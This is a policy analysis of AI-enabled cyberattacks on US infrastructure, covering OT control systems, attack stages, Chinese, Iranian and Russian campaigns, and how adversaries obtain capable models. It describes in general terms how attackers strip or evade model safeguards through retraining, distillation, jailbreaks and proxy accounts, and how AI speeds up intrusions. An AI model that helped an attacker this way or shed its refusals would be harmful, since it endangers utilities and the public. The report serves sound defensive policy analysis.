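# AI-enabled cyberattacks on US critical infrastructure: could adversary models match US offensive capability?

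## Infrastructure attacks and three meanings of "matching" the United States

Critical infrastructure includes power, water, telecommunications and transport systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a 2001 US statute defined it as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The federal government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Private companies own many of these systems, and thousands of utilities and rural cooperatives, some very small, supply the country's electricity.

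Hostile states already break into American infrastructure systems. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, describes a decade of Chinese work to get inside American water, energy, telecommunications and transport networks. Much of that work is pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon is the most familiar case. AI models have meanwhile become capable at hacking, and American companies make the best ones. Could China, Iran, Russia or North Korea use AI to attack American infrastructure as ably as the best US models would allow?

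The answer depends on what is being compared. In late 2026, the best Chinese model is months behind the best American one, but attackers' skill already matches the defences of some small-town utilities.

### A water plant and its controllers

A water plant that supplies a town of 8,000 people might have two kinds of computer systems. Staff use office IT, made up of ordinary computers, to send email, bill customers and store engineering drawings. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. For example, a sensor measures the water level in the storage tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a target that an engineer has set and switches a pump on or off. Another PLC meters the chlorine.

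NIST, the US standards agency, describes this arrangement as a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures the process, and a controller uses the reading to adjust an actuator (a valve, breaker or motor) that changes the process. The loop repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. An operator follows it on a screen and can change the target value there. If the automation fails, the staff can usually run the pumps by hand. Some hazardous sites, mainly chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities, also have a safety system that shuts the process down when a reading crosses a limit. Engineers traditionally kept this system separate from the ordinary controls, though some newer designs connect the two.

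OT is harder to defend than office computers for some practical reasons. An office computer lasts three to five years, and its owner can patch and restart it overnight. A controller often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer. Restarting it may interrupt the water supply, so the plant has to wait for the vendor to test an update, then schedule it days or weeks ahead. Some older devices have no encryption or password protection and lack the computing power to add them. Widely known flaws can therefore stay unpatched for years. Isolation and unusual communication methods used to give OT some protection, but NIST points out that cheap standard networking has replaced much of that older technology and left OT less isolated from the outside world.

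According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), water utilities in at least seven states reported incidents in the few days after 27 July 2026. The intruders reached PLCs connected directly to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It also said the intruders were targeting utilities of all sizes, including through cellular modems that operators or contractors had installed and that might not be in any inventory.

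*Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that more than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota. Officials in Minnesota and elsewhere had no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe. In August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reported that groups linked to Iran were suspected.

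### The stages of an attack

The July intruders took a shortcut, but an attack on a better-defended plant takes longer. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides such an attack into two parts. In the first, attackers get into the network and gather information, much as spies would. In the second, they use that information to build, test and deliver something that affects the physical process. The two parts together involve roughly six stages, and AI helps with some much more than others.

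Attackers start with reconnaissance. They want to know whose controllers the plant uses, which contractor maintains them, and whether any device is visible from the internet. Most of this work is reading and sorting public material, which a model can do for thousands of utilities in the time a person would need for a handful.

To gain entry, attackers may send a deceptive email, log in with a stolen password or exploit a software flaw. A model can write a convincing email to the plant's billing clerk. It can also look for flaws, including zero-days, which have no fix because the software's maker doesn't know about them. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee, pointed out that researchers at Berkeley had used early-2025 models to find 15 zero-days in open-source software, and that the newest models could find previously unknown flaws on their own.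 Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading American AI companies support. For the water plant, this ability may matter less than it sounds, because an attacker who can use an old, unpatched flaw doesn't need a new one.

The attackers then widen their access from the clerk's computer by looking for other machines, more passwords and useful files. They also set up backup routes into the network in case the defenders find one. This stage is slow, with many dead ends, and used to occupy a skilled person for long stretches. An AI agent, a model that acts over many steps with little supervision, can keep working on it unattended. According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used agents to do reconnaissance, exploit flaws, move through networks and steal data.

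The attackers must next cross from the office network into the control network. A well-designed plant separates the two with a firewall, or with a gateway that lets data flow out of the control network but not in. The attackers need a link that somebody has left open, often a vendor's maintenance connection. They can use a model to analyze stolen network diagrams and suggest where that link might be, though this helps far less if the plant allows very few links. If a plant's PLC is on the open internet, attackers don't have to cross between networks, and Assante and Lee noted in 2015 that they could then bypass the whole first part of an operation.

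Once the attackers reach the controllers, they must understand the physical process, including which PLC runs which pump, what each setting does, what would trip an alarm and what an operator would notice. Assante and Lee considered this the main difference between an industrial attack and an ordinary one, because anyone who wants a predictable physical result has to know the engineering closely and then test the attack on similar equipment, which can take a long time. AI has started to shorten the time needed to learn the engineering. Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks told the Axios reporter Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that attackers once had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could target it. A model can process the manuals and explain a stolen control program line by line. It cannot supply facts about the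 town's pipes that only the plant's own files or staff hold, and testing the attack still requires real equipment or a good simulation.

Last, the attackers cause an effect and, if they want more than a brief nuisance, sustain it. Assante and Lee rated simple disruption as much easier than making a process misbehave in a chosen way or keeping the ability to strike again. Locking operators out of a PLC is relatively easy. Overfilling a tank for hours while the screen shows a normal level is much harder, but it is not hypothetical. According to a CISA advisory of 22 July quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Iranian hackers had altered controller logic, "allowing systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators." A model could help attackers write such changes and revise them as operators respond, at many sites at once. Much still depends on the people at the plant. The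 FBI and EPA listed the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each utility was affected in July.

AI saves attackers the most effort on reading, searching and writing code, and the least on work that requires physical equipment or local knowledge. The best official evidence fits that pattern. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers were using AI-written scripts against a widely used family of controllers. The agencies judged that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools of this kind, and that the attackers were probably still scouting and preparing. A script that can read from and write to a PLC is a real step towards damaging a plant, but it doesn't give attackers knowledge of what the equipment the PLC controls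 is for.

### Models, and the software around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Meserole's examples in June 2026 were Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both companies have released stronger models since. These are closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and can monitor for suspicious accounts and block them. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A hacking unit can run such a model on its own machines, where no developer can see the requests, and can retrain it to stop refusing them.

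A state without its own frontier model therefore faces a trade-off between a stronger model whose provider can monitor its use and a weaker one it can use privately. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, makes that trade-off less sharp. Meserole warned that it can transfer a closed model's abilities to a new model without the safeguards, and that once a developer releases the new model openly, attackers of every kind can use it.

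The model is also only part of the hacking system. By itself, it takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request to use one, such as to search a folder of stolen documents. The harness runs the search, records the result and returns it to the model, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. Even an excellent model will keep repeating the same failed approach if the harness loses track of earlier results, and its knowledge of PLCs is of no use if the harness cannot open a control program.

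Ranking countries by their models is harder because a score on a hacking test measures a model and a harness together. An experienced team with a somewhat weaker model and a harness refined for one make of controller might well do better against that controller than a novice with the best model and a generic harness.

### What "match" can mean

The narrowest meaning is model parity, in which the adversary's best model equals the best US model. Ferren and colleagues write that the United States leads China in AI "only by months", so China is close to model parity but does not have it. Iran and North Korea, which have produced no comparable models, are much further away. The lag can be measured as the number of months between a capability appearing in the best US model and appearing in an adversary's.

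Operational parity is a broader standard, under which the adversary's whole hacking operation equals that of the United States, including its people, intelligence, existing footholds and money as well as its model. Ferren and colleagues write that the sophistication, scale and strategic alignment of China's cyber apparatus rival those of the United States. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since both countries keep most of their capabilities secret, and their report argues for a stronger American response. The judgement is consistent with their other claim, because China can be months behind in AI and still match the United States in hacking. A team that already has access to a network may get by with a weaker model.

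The remaining meaning is sufficiency, in which the adversary is good enough to beat the defences of a given American utility. This compares the attacker with the defender rather than with the best US model.

An example with invented numbers shows how sufficiency can hold without model parity. Attacking skill and target difficulty are scored on the same scale from 0 to 100. The best US model, in a good harness, scores 90, and the adversary's scores 70. The plant described above has a PLC on the open internet with no password, so locking its operators out rates 10 for difficulty. A neighbouring plant has taken its PLCs off the internet and keeps a well-maintained barrier between its two networks, so the same attack there rates 80.

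| | Difficulty | Adversary's system (70) | Best US system (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with an exposed PLC | 10 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Neighbouring plant | 80 | fails | succeeds |

If *a* is the adversary's skill, *u* the best US skill and *d* the difficulty of the target, model parity requires *a* ≥ *u*, while sufficiency requires only *a* ≥ *d*. When *d* ≤ *a* < *u*, as at the first plant, the adversary's skill is sufficient but not equal to the best US skill. The US lead changes the outcome only for targets where *a* < *d* ≤ *u*, such as the neighbouring plant, and only until the adversary catches up. No US lead, however long, protects the first plant, but disconnecting its PLC from the internet would.

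Neither skill nor difficulty is a single number. The same plant might have a difficulty of 10 for locking out the operators and 75 for quietly overfilling a tank for a day, so a claim that an adversary can "beat" a utility means little unless it specifies the harm. The July campaign is good evidence of sufficiency at the low end of that range. The suspected attackers came from a country with no frontier model, and neither the FBI and EPA nor CISA mentioned AI in their July warnings about the campaign. Sabin noted in late August that the disruption appeared limited.

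Some small utilities have escaped attack because they were not worth a skilled hacker's time, and Meserole expects that protection to fade as attackers automate more of the work. An adversary that already had the skill to breach these utilities may now find it worthwhile, even if the gap between its best model and the best American one has not narrowed.

Conversely, an adversary that stole the best US model would immediately have model parity, at 90 on the invented scale. It could still fail to do lasting harm to a plant that has a one-way gateway, no route in from the internet, and a night shift that knows how to run the pumps by hand.

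## What state hacking forces bring without AI

In February 2024, US agencies disclosed that Chinese government hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The hackers had therefore got in by about 2019, when no AI model could have given them useful help. Any estimate of what AI adds has to start from that baseline, because China would be giving its models to organisations that already have footholds, tools, money and practice. Russia's experience is different, because its hackers have repeatedly cut off people's electricity.

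### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States and four allies exposed the hacking group Volt Typhoon in May 2023. Its early victims included organisations on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific with large military bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft then had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

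Nine months later, the agencies confirmed in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that the group had entered the office networks of energy, transport and water organisations as well as communications ones. Some were small organisations with weak security, but larger organisations or important locations depended on them.

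The hackers typically studied an organisation and its IT staff, then broke in through a flaw in a device at the edge of the network, such as a firewall or router. Once inside, they looked for an administrator's password and used it to copy the database of everyone's login details, which let them sign in as employees.

They stayed hidden mainly by "living off the land", which means using the administrative tools already on the victim's computers and hardly any malware, so security software had little to detect. They deleted selected logs, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. They also sent their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers to disguise its origin. Operators did most of this by typing commands by hand, and CISA cited industry reports of them adjusting a command and trying it again.

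The agencies concluded with high confidence, for several reasons, that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical operations. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. Once the hackers had the passwords, they went quiet, took little else, and came back over the years to refresh them. At one victim, they probably copied the login database from three servers over four years. They also showed a particular interest in operational technology (OT). They tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment, and in one confirmed case they moved into a control system and were in position to reach a second.

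The published evidence of China's access is much stronger than the evidence that it can do damage. It includes one confirmed entry into a control system but no attempt to operate the equipment. China may have built tools to operate such equipment and tested them on its own replicas, where American investigators would not see them, or it may not have done so yet.

Volt Typhoon kept operating after it was exposed. In early 2024 the FBI disrupted the KV Botnet, the group's network of hijacked routers. Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reported that the hackers quickly set up new servers, and that researchers saw traffic moving across them again by September. The group had also already started on a replacement. Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026) described findings by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecom company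 Lumen, about a relay system called Silent Train that the group has used since late 2023. The hackers join hijacked devices into a chain, use it for about four hours on average, and then take it apart. They can build a new chain in under two minutes. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said the system was hard to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down."

Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency-service organisations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, added Energy Department facilities and utilities, citing unnamed sources. The victims also include universities and IT firms, so the total is not a count of utilities that China could switch off. Horka warned that the list was incomplete. Several of the group's zero-day campaigns targeted software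 that manages many networks centrally, where one flaw can expose many organisations.

### Salt Typhoon

Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into hundreds of telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Charter, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). It did so to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. According to the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), the hackers often altered routers to keep long-term access and used trusted connections to move from one network to the next.

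Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, wrote in Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* that the group copied conversations and built the ability to track American intelligence officers and law enforcement agents around the country. She thinks officials will almost certainly never learn the full extent of the operation.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the government had received a warning about a "perilous" situation in national telecom networks four years earlier. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a House investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and data-centre space in the United States despite federal crackdowns. It also reported that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's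 servers.

T-Mobile did better than its competitors. Its staff searched for suspicious activity for months and caught the intrusion early. The company's security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the affected machine's cable.

Salt Typhoon was a spying operation, and public accounts describe no attempt to interrupt service. But an intruder who can change a router's settings to copy traffic can usually stop the traffic too, so defenders can't tell from the access alone whether it is meant for spying or disruption.

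### How China compares with the United States

Published assessments of China's cyber power have risen a great deal in five years. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, put the United States alone in its top tier and China in the second. Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted the relieved tone of a newspaper headline that put China at least a decade behind the United States. In its annual report for 2025, the Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, wrote that China is now "probably" equal to the United States in offensive cyber capabilities.

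Part of that change arises because the 2021 ranking covered all aspects of cyber power, including defence, while the Dutch MIVD judged only offence. The MIVD also didn't publish the evidence behind its judgement. In its 2025 threat assessment, the US intelligence community called China's capabilities formidable but did not declare parity, according to The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*.

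The most direct argument for parity is *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a commentary by Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Shah cites the Dutch judgement as "on an even footing", omitting the "probably". Shah goes further than parity, arguing that China outpaces the United States in offensive capabilities. The argument covers sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy.

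Shah bases the case for China's sophistication mainly on the two Typhoon campaigns and, more speculatively, on suggestions that China already has a flaw-finding system comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. The case for stealth is that thousands of Chinese operators now use edge devices, covert relay networks and living-off-the-land techniques, so the United States and its allies don't know which of their systems China could disrupt. On strategy, Shah credits China with pursuing a consistent aim for many years, and its current five-year plan includes becoming a cyber superpower more quickly.

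Scale is the best-documented part of what state hacking forces bring. CSIS describes a pipeline of competitions, universities, training ranges and militia units that includes hundreds of thousands of people. That is the size of the talent pool, and the number of working state hackers must be far smaller. The state also has two sources of help that the US government doesn't have in the same form.

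The first is a Chinese law on software flaws. Since September 2021, it has required companies that make network products to report newly discovered flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. It also restricts what researchers may publish before a fix is available, and bars them from passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Governments have a defensive reason to want such reports, but a fix often takes weeks, and meanwhile Chinese agencies may know about a flaw that most of the product's users do not. American agencies also look for and buy flaws, but no US law requires every manufacturer to report its unfixed ones to the government. Shah regards the Chinese law as one reason China's supply of flaws is faster and more flexible than America's.

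It is hard to tell from outside how much the law contributes. China-linked groups doubled their use of zero-days in 2025, according to Google research reported by The Record, but China's military also searches for flaws itself. The MIVD observed several parts of one military unit competing to find flaws in the same type of edge device, which could reflect either energy or duplicated effort.

China also has a large market of hacking contractors. NSA and its partners linked Salt Typhoon to several Chinese companies that sell to the Ministry of State Security and the military, and named three of them. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* judged that one of the three, Sichuan Juxinhe, was probably a front with little real business. Lumen described another supplier that provides Chinese espionage operators with a preconfigured access device and a ready-made relay network to hide behind. Integrity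 Technology Group, another company, controlled a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices that a group called Flax Typhoon used in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026). Suppliers like these save a hacking unit from having to build its own infrastructure and let it replace what it loses.

The Council on Foreign Relations report from September 2026 is similarly alarming, but for different reasons. Ferren and colleagues describe a "widening asymmetry", in which China can threaten systems that the United States needs "to fight, govern, and function", while the United States has neither the defences nor the credible deterrent to change China's calculation. They blame much of this on American neglect (insecure products, old equipment and unsteady policy), so the asymmetry could widen even if Chinese hackers got no better.

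Both think tanks want the US government to do more, and both acknowledge American strengths. Shah warns against making China look invincible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, Adam Segal, a co-author of the September report, lists technology companies, alliances and economic tools among US advantages. On the public evidence, China is at least close to operational parity with the US in getting into networks and staying there, but nobody has shown publicly that it is equally good at causing physical effects.

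### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has the longest public record of attacking a power grid. In December 2015, hackers from its military intelligence service took over operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The hackers had been in the companies' office networks for months before the attack. They also damaged devices the companies needed for remote control and flooded a call centre with calls. Crews restored the supply by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

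A year later the same group cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time with malware that could send commands directly to grid equipment. In October 2022 it tripped breakers at a Ukrainian substation around the time of a wave of missile strikes. The outages were short, and they came from a well-resourced force with years of practice on one neighbouring country's grid.

According to the MIVD, Ukraine, especially its energy and logistics sectors, remains the top priority for Russian cyber sabotage, but Russia might direct more of that capacity at NATO countries once the war ends. Less skilled groups that support Russia already harass American targets. In December 2025, CISA warned of opportunistic attacks on critical infrastructure by pro-Russian "hacktivists."

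Iran has carried out simpler attacks on poorly protected equipment. In 2013, an Iranian hacker got into the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, but could not have moved its gate, which staff had disconnected for maintenance. In late 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards defaced controllers at several American water utilities. Some of the controllers still had the manufacturer's default password.

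The suspected Iranian campaign of July 2026 did more harm than either. At least 12 states reported attacks that month, according to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren and Segal, 2026). The paper also cites a Telegraph report that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in August, and reports that Iran expanded its efforts in September to American electricity and telecom networks. If the Telegraph report is accurate, the shutdown was more serious than anything in the earlier Iranian cases, though the public account gives little detail about how the hackers did it.

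North Korea has shown the least ability to attack physical systems, and there is no public case of it manipulating industrial equipment to produce a planned effect. Its hackers are best known for theft, including about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025. In 2014 they stole and leaked documents from South Korea's nuclear operator but did not affect its reactors. In 2017 their WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals and halted some factories by locking ordinary computers.

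### What is known of American operations

The most sophisticated publicly known attack on industrial equipment is probably American. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, was malware written for the Siemens controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed while replaying normal readings to the operators. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together and tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Neither government has officially acknowledged involvement.

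Stuxnet is the standard example of what a cyberattack requires to produce a precise physical effect. Its makers needed several zero-days, a way to reach a plant that had no internet connection, detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and working centrifuges to practise on. An AI model might now find the software flaws with little effort, but it would not supply the test equipment.

More recent operations are known mostly from leaks and hints. The United States carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported by The Washington Post in 2013. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code inside Russia's power grid, largely as a warning. After American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, President Trump credited American expertise with causing a blackout in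 Caracas, but he didn't say whether it was done by hacking or bombing.

Almost everything else is secret, including which foreign systems US hackers are in, how often they succeed and how quickly they could cause damage. Segal quotes Trump saying after the Beijing summit in May 2026 that he had told Chinese officials, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about."

Secrecy skews public comparisons of Chinese and American hacking. American companies and agencies publish long reports on Chinese intrusions, while China publishes accusations against the NSA with less technical evidence. Published cases therefore include far more Chinese activity than American. This bias affects any claim that China has overtaken the United States, but not the evidence of what China has done inside American networks.

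### Why hold access without using it

China has apparently been able to disrupt some American utilities for years, and no public evidence shows that it has caused an outage. The simplest explanation is that the access would be more useful later. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would need civilian ports, railways, power and water to move troops and supplies across the Pacific, and a few days of disruption might matter a great deal. In peacetime, an outage in a few towns would gain China very little, would prompt utilities to hunt for intruders, and might bring retaliation.

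Access to infrastructure can also serve as a threat. In December 2024, Chinese officials met members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva. The Chinese side linked the infrastructure intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as an admission. Until then, Chinese officials had blamed a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks* cites a former official who said the Americans also heard a warning about Taiwan.

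All of this rests on anonymous American accounts of a vague conversation. If the reading is right, China gained something from being caught, because a foothold can deter only an opponent who knows about it. A partly exposed one might make a president hesitate, provided the defenders can't be sure they have found all of it.

Holding access also does not prove that a state has decided to use it. Militaries prepare for wars they hope to avoid, and the United States has reportedly gained similar access to Russia's grid. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Pusztaszeri and Harding) argues that China sees no hard line between peace and conflict. On that view, pre-positioning is routine for China and gives little indication of when an attack might come.

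US deterrence efforts have not stopped the intrusions. The Justice Department and FBI disabled a Chinese relay network in 2024, removed malware from more than 4,000 US computers in 2025, and in August 2026 seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used against targets including NASA and the Federal Reserve. The hacking in that last case had gone on for years, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). Ferren and colleagues judge that such actions disrupted individual campaigns but did not meaningfully reduce China's capacity. Shah would abandon the idea of cyber deterrence altogether.

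Washington has also sent mixed signals. Segal thinks Trump undermined the deterrent message by treating American and Chinese hacking as equivalent. The administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 favours offence but doesn't mention China, Iran, Russia or North Korea, according to a critique from the Council on Foreign Relations.

Deterrence may still be working at a higher threshold, by discouraging China from using its access to cause damage. No one has shown that China has done so. Fear of American retaliation could be part of the reason, and so could the lack of a strong enough reason to attack. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in peacetime and would predict different behaviour only in a crisis.

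The suspected Iranian attacks show that the threshold for using access differs between states. Whoever broke into the water utilities in July used their access almost at once. They had little to lose, because exposed controllers with weak passwords are easy to find and there are many of them. Volt Typhoon would lose much more by using a foothold it had maintained for five years. If AI makes such footholds much easier to replace, China will have less reason to save them for a war.

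## How adversaries obtain capable models

A hacking unit can get a capable AI model in five ways. Developers in its own country can train one, or they can copy some of an American model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation). The unit can also download a model that someone else has published, use an American model under a false identity, or steal an American model's weights (the file of trained parameters) and run the model itself. These routes overlap. For example, a Chinese company might train a model partly on an American model's answers and then publish it, and Iran and North Korea could then download it.

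### Training a model at home

Training a frontier model takes specialist engineers, enormous amounts of text and code, and thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. The US government has concentrated on restricting access to the chips. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has changed the terms several times, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its stronger chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

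The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US export limits. That came to 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure covers the final training run but, as DeepSeek acknowledged, not earlier research and experiments, so it greatly understates what a newcomer would have to spend.

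Chip controls limit how large a model a Chinese company can train and how many experiments it can run, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from competing. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) described Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as powerful and increasingly popular in the United States. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a spring 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, was more optimistic about the controls, arguing that their effects would compound and, together with heavy American investment, might preserve or widen the US lead.

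Chip controls probably matter less once a model exists. A hacking unit needs only enough chips to run its own agents, far fewer than a company needs to serve millions of customers. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that British government testers spent about $42 on each successful simulated attack with a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. No plausible chip shortage would stop a state from running attacks at that cost.

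American AI firms can do little about this route beyond keeping their training methods secret. Washington and the chip makers control the rest.

### 360's flaw-finding system

A state can also get more out of a weaker model by building a better system around it, as the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 says it has done. In June 2026 its founder, Zhou Hongyi, conceded that Chinese models "still have a 20%-30% gap in base capability", according to Quartz (2026). Zhou didn't explain what the percentage measures, and it can't be converted into a lag in months. The Decoder reported that 360 tries to make up the difference with agents that combine models, security expertise and automated tools.

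360's claims have grown quickly. By April the company claimed to have found nearly 1,000 previously unknown software flaws, including some in Microsoft Office (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the flaws came from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. In June 360 presented Tulongfeng, a tool that it said had found 3,432 flaws, and a companion tool for defence.

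According to 360, Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 flaws it claimed to have found, or about 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify either number. The rest may be real flaws that nobody has reviewed yet, or they may include duplicates and harmless bugs. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reports that Eugenio Benincasa, an ETH Zurich researcher who analysed the April claims, thinks the underlying capability is maturing even if 360 has exaggerated. His view seems fair, as there is moderate evidence that 360 has a working system, but only weak evidence that it equals Mythos, the restricted Anthropic model that 360 presents as its rival.

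360's results would probably reach state hackers. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* lists 360 among the companies that supply flaws and expertise directly to the Chinese government. Atlantic Council researchers also found that China's offensive hacking industry was already closely tied to its AI institutions. OODA Loop, a security and technology site, argues that tools like Tulongfeng favour attackers whatever their makers intend, because organisations already struggle to fix known flaws. Water utilities with 15-year-old controllers have this difficulty.

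In a commentary for CSIS, Shah goes further and suggests that China had its own version of Mythos "a few years ago". Shah calls this version more scalable and autonomous than Anthropic's, and infers that, if so, China would be years ahead in AI tools for finding flaws. The commentary doesn't name the system or its developer, or give any test results.

China's contests in automated flaw-finding make it plausible that it has some kind of system. It has held them since 2017, when a team from a military university won the first. The military began running its own two years later, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But those contests began before language models could do this work, and the US military had held a similar one in 2016. A Chinese tool developed from this work could be useful without being comparable to Mythos. Zhou's admission of a gap is also hard to reconcile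 with a Chinese lead of several years, although someone at a private company might not know about a secret military system. The evidence for the CSIS suggestion is very weak, and no estimate of China's position should depend on it.

### Downloading an open-weight model

An adversary needs an internet connection to download a published model and enough chips to run it. A hacking unit can then retrain the model on its own material, such as records of past operations or manuals for one make of controller, for a small fraction of the original training cost.

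Capable models are available this way. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it "matches the performance of Claude Mythos 5" on the institute's new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers. Martin reported that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that the testers didn't need to jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). The ranges had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi could break into a well-run utility.

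There is less evidence of how states use such models. The Cipher Brief article states that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models, but it does not say that the military hacks with them. The lack of public cases proves little, because a unit that runs a model on its own machines leaves no record with the developer.

Iran and North Korea gain the most from this route, but they have to wait for published models to catch up with closed ones. The British institute estimates that the best published model is about four to seven months behind the best closed one.

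An American firm can keep its own weights private, but it cannot control what Moonshot publishes. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. American firms can affect future releases only indirectly, by making their own models harder to distil, so that the next open-weight model is weaker or arrives later.

### Distillation from American models

To distil a stronger model, a developer needs a reasonably good model of its own to start from, chips for the extra training, and enough access to the stronger model to collect its answers to a huge number of questions. The stronger model's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the answer.

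Distillation is a common technique, which academics also use. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google's fast Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from its larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation.

Accusations against Chinese companies became more specific during 2026. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation so far in their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026), which named those three companies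 along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

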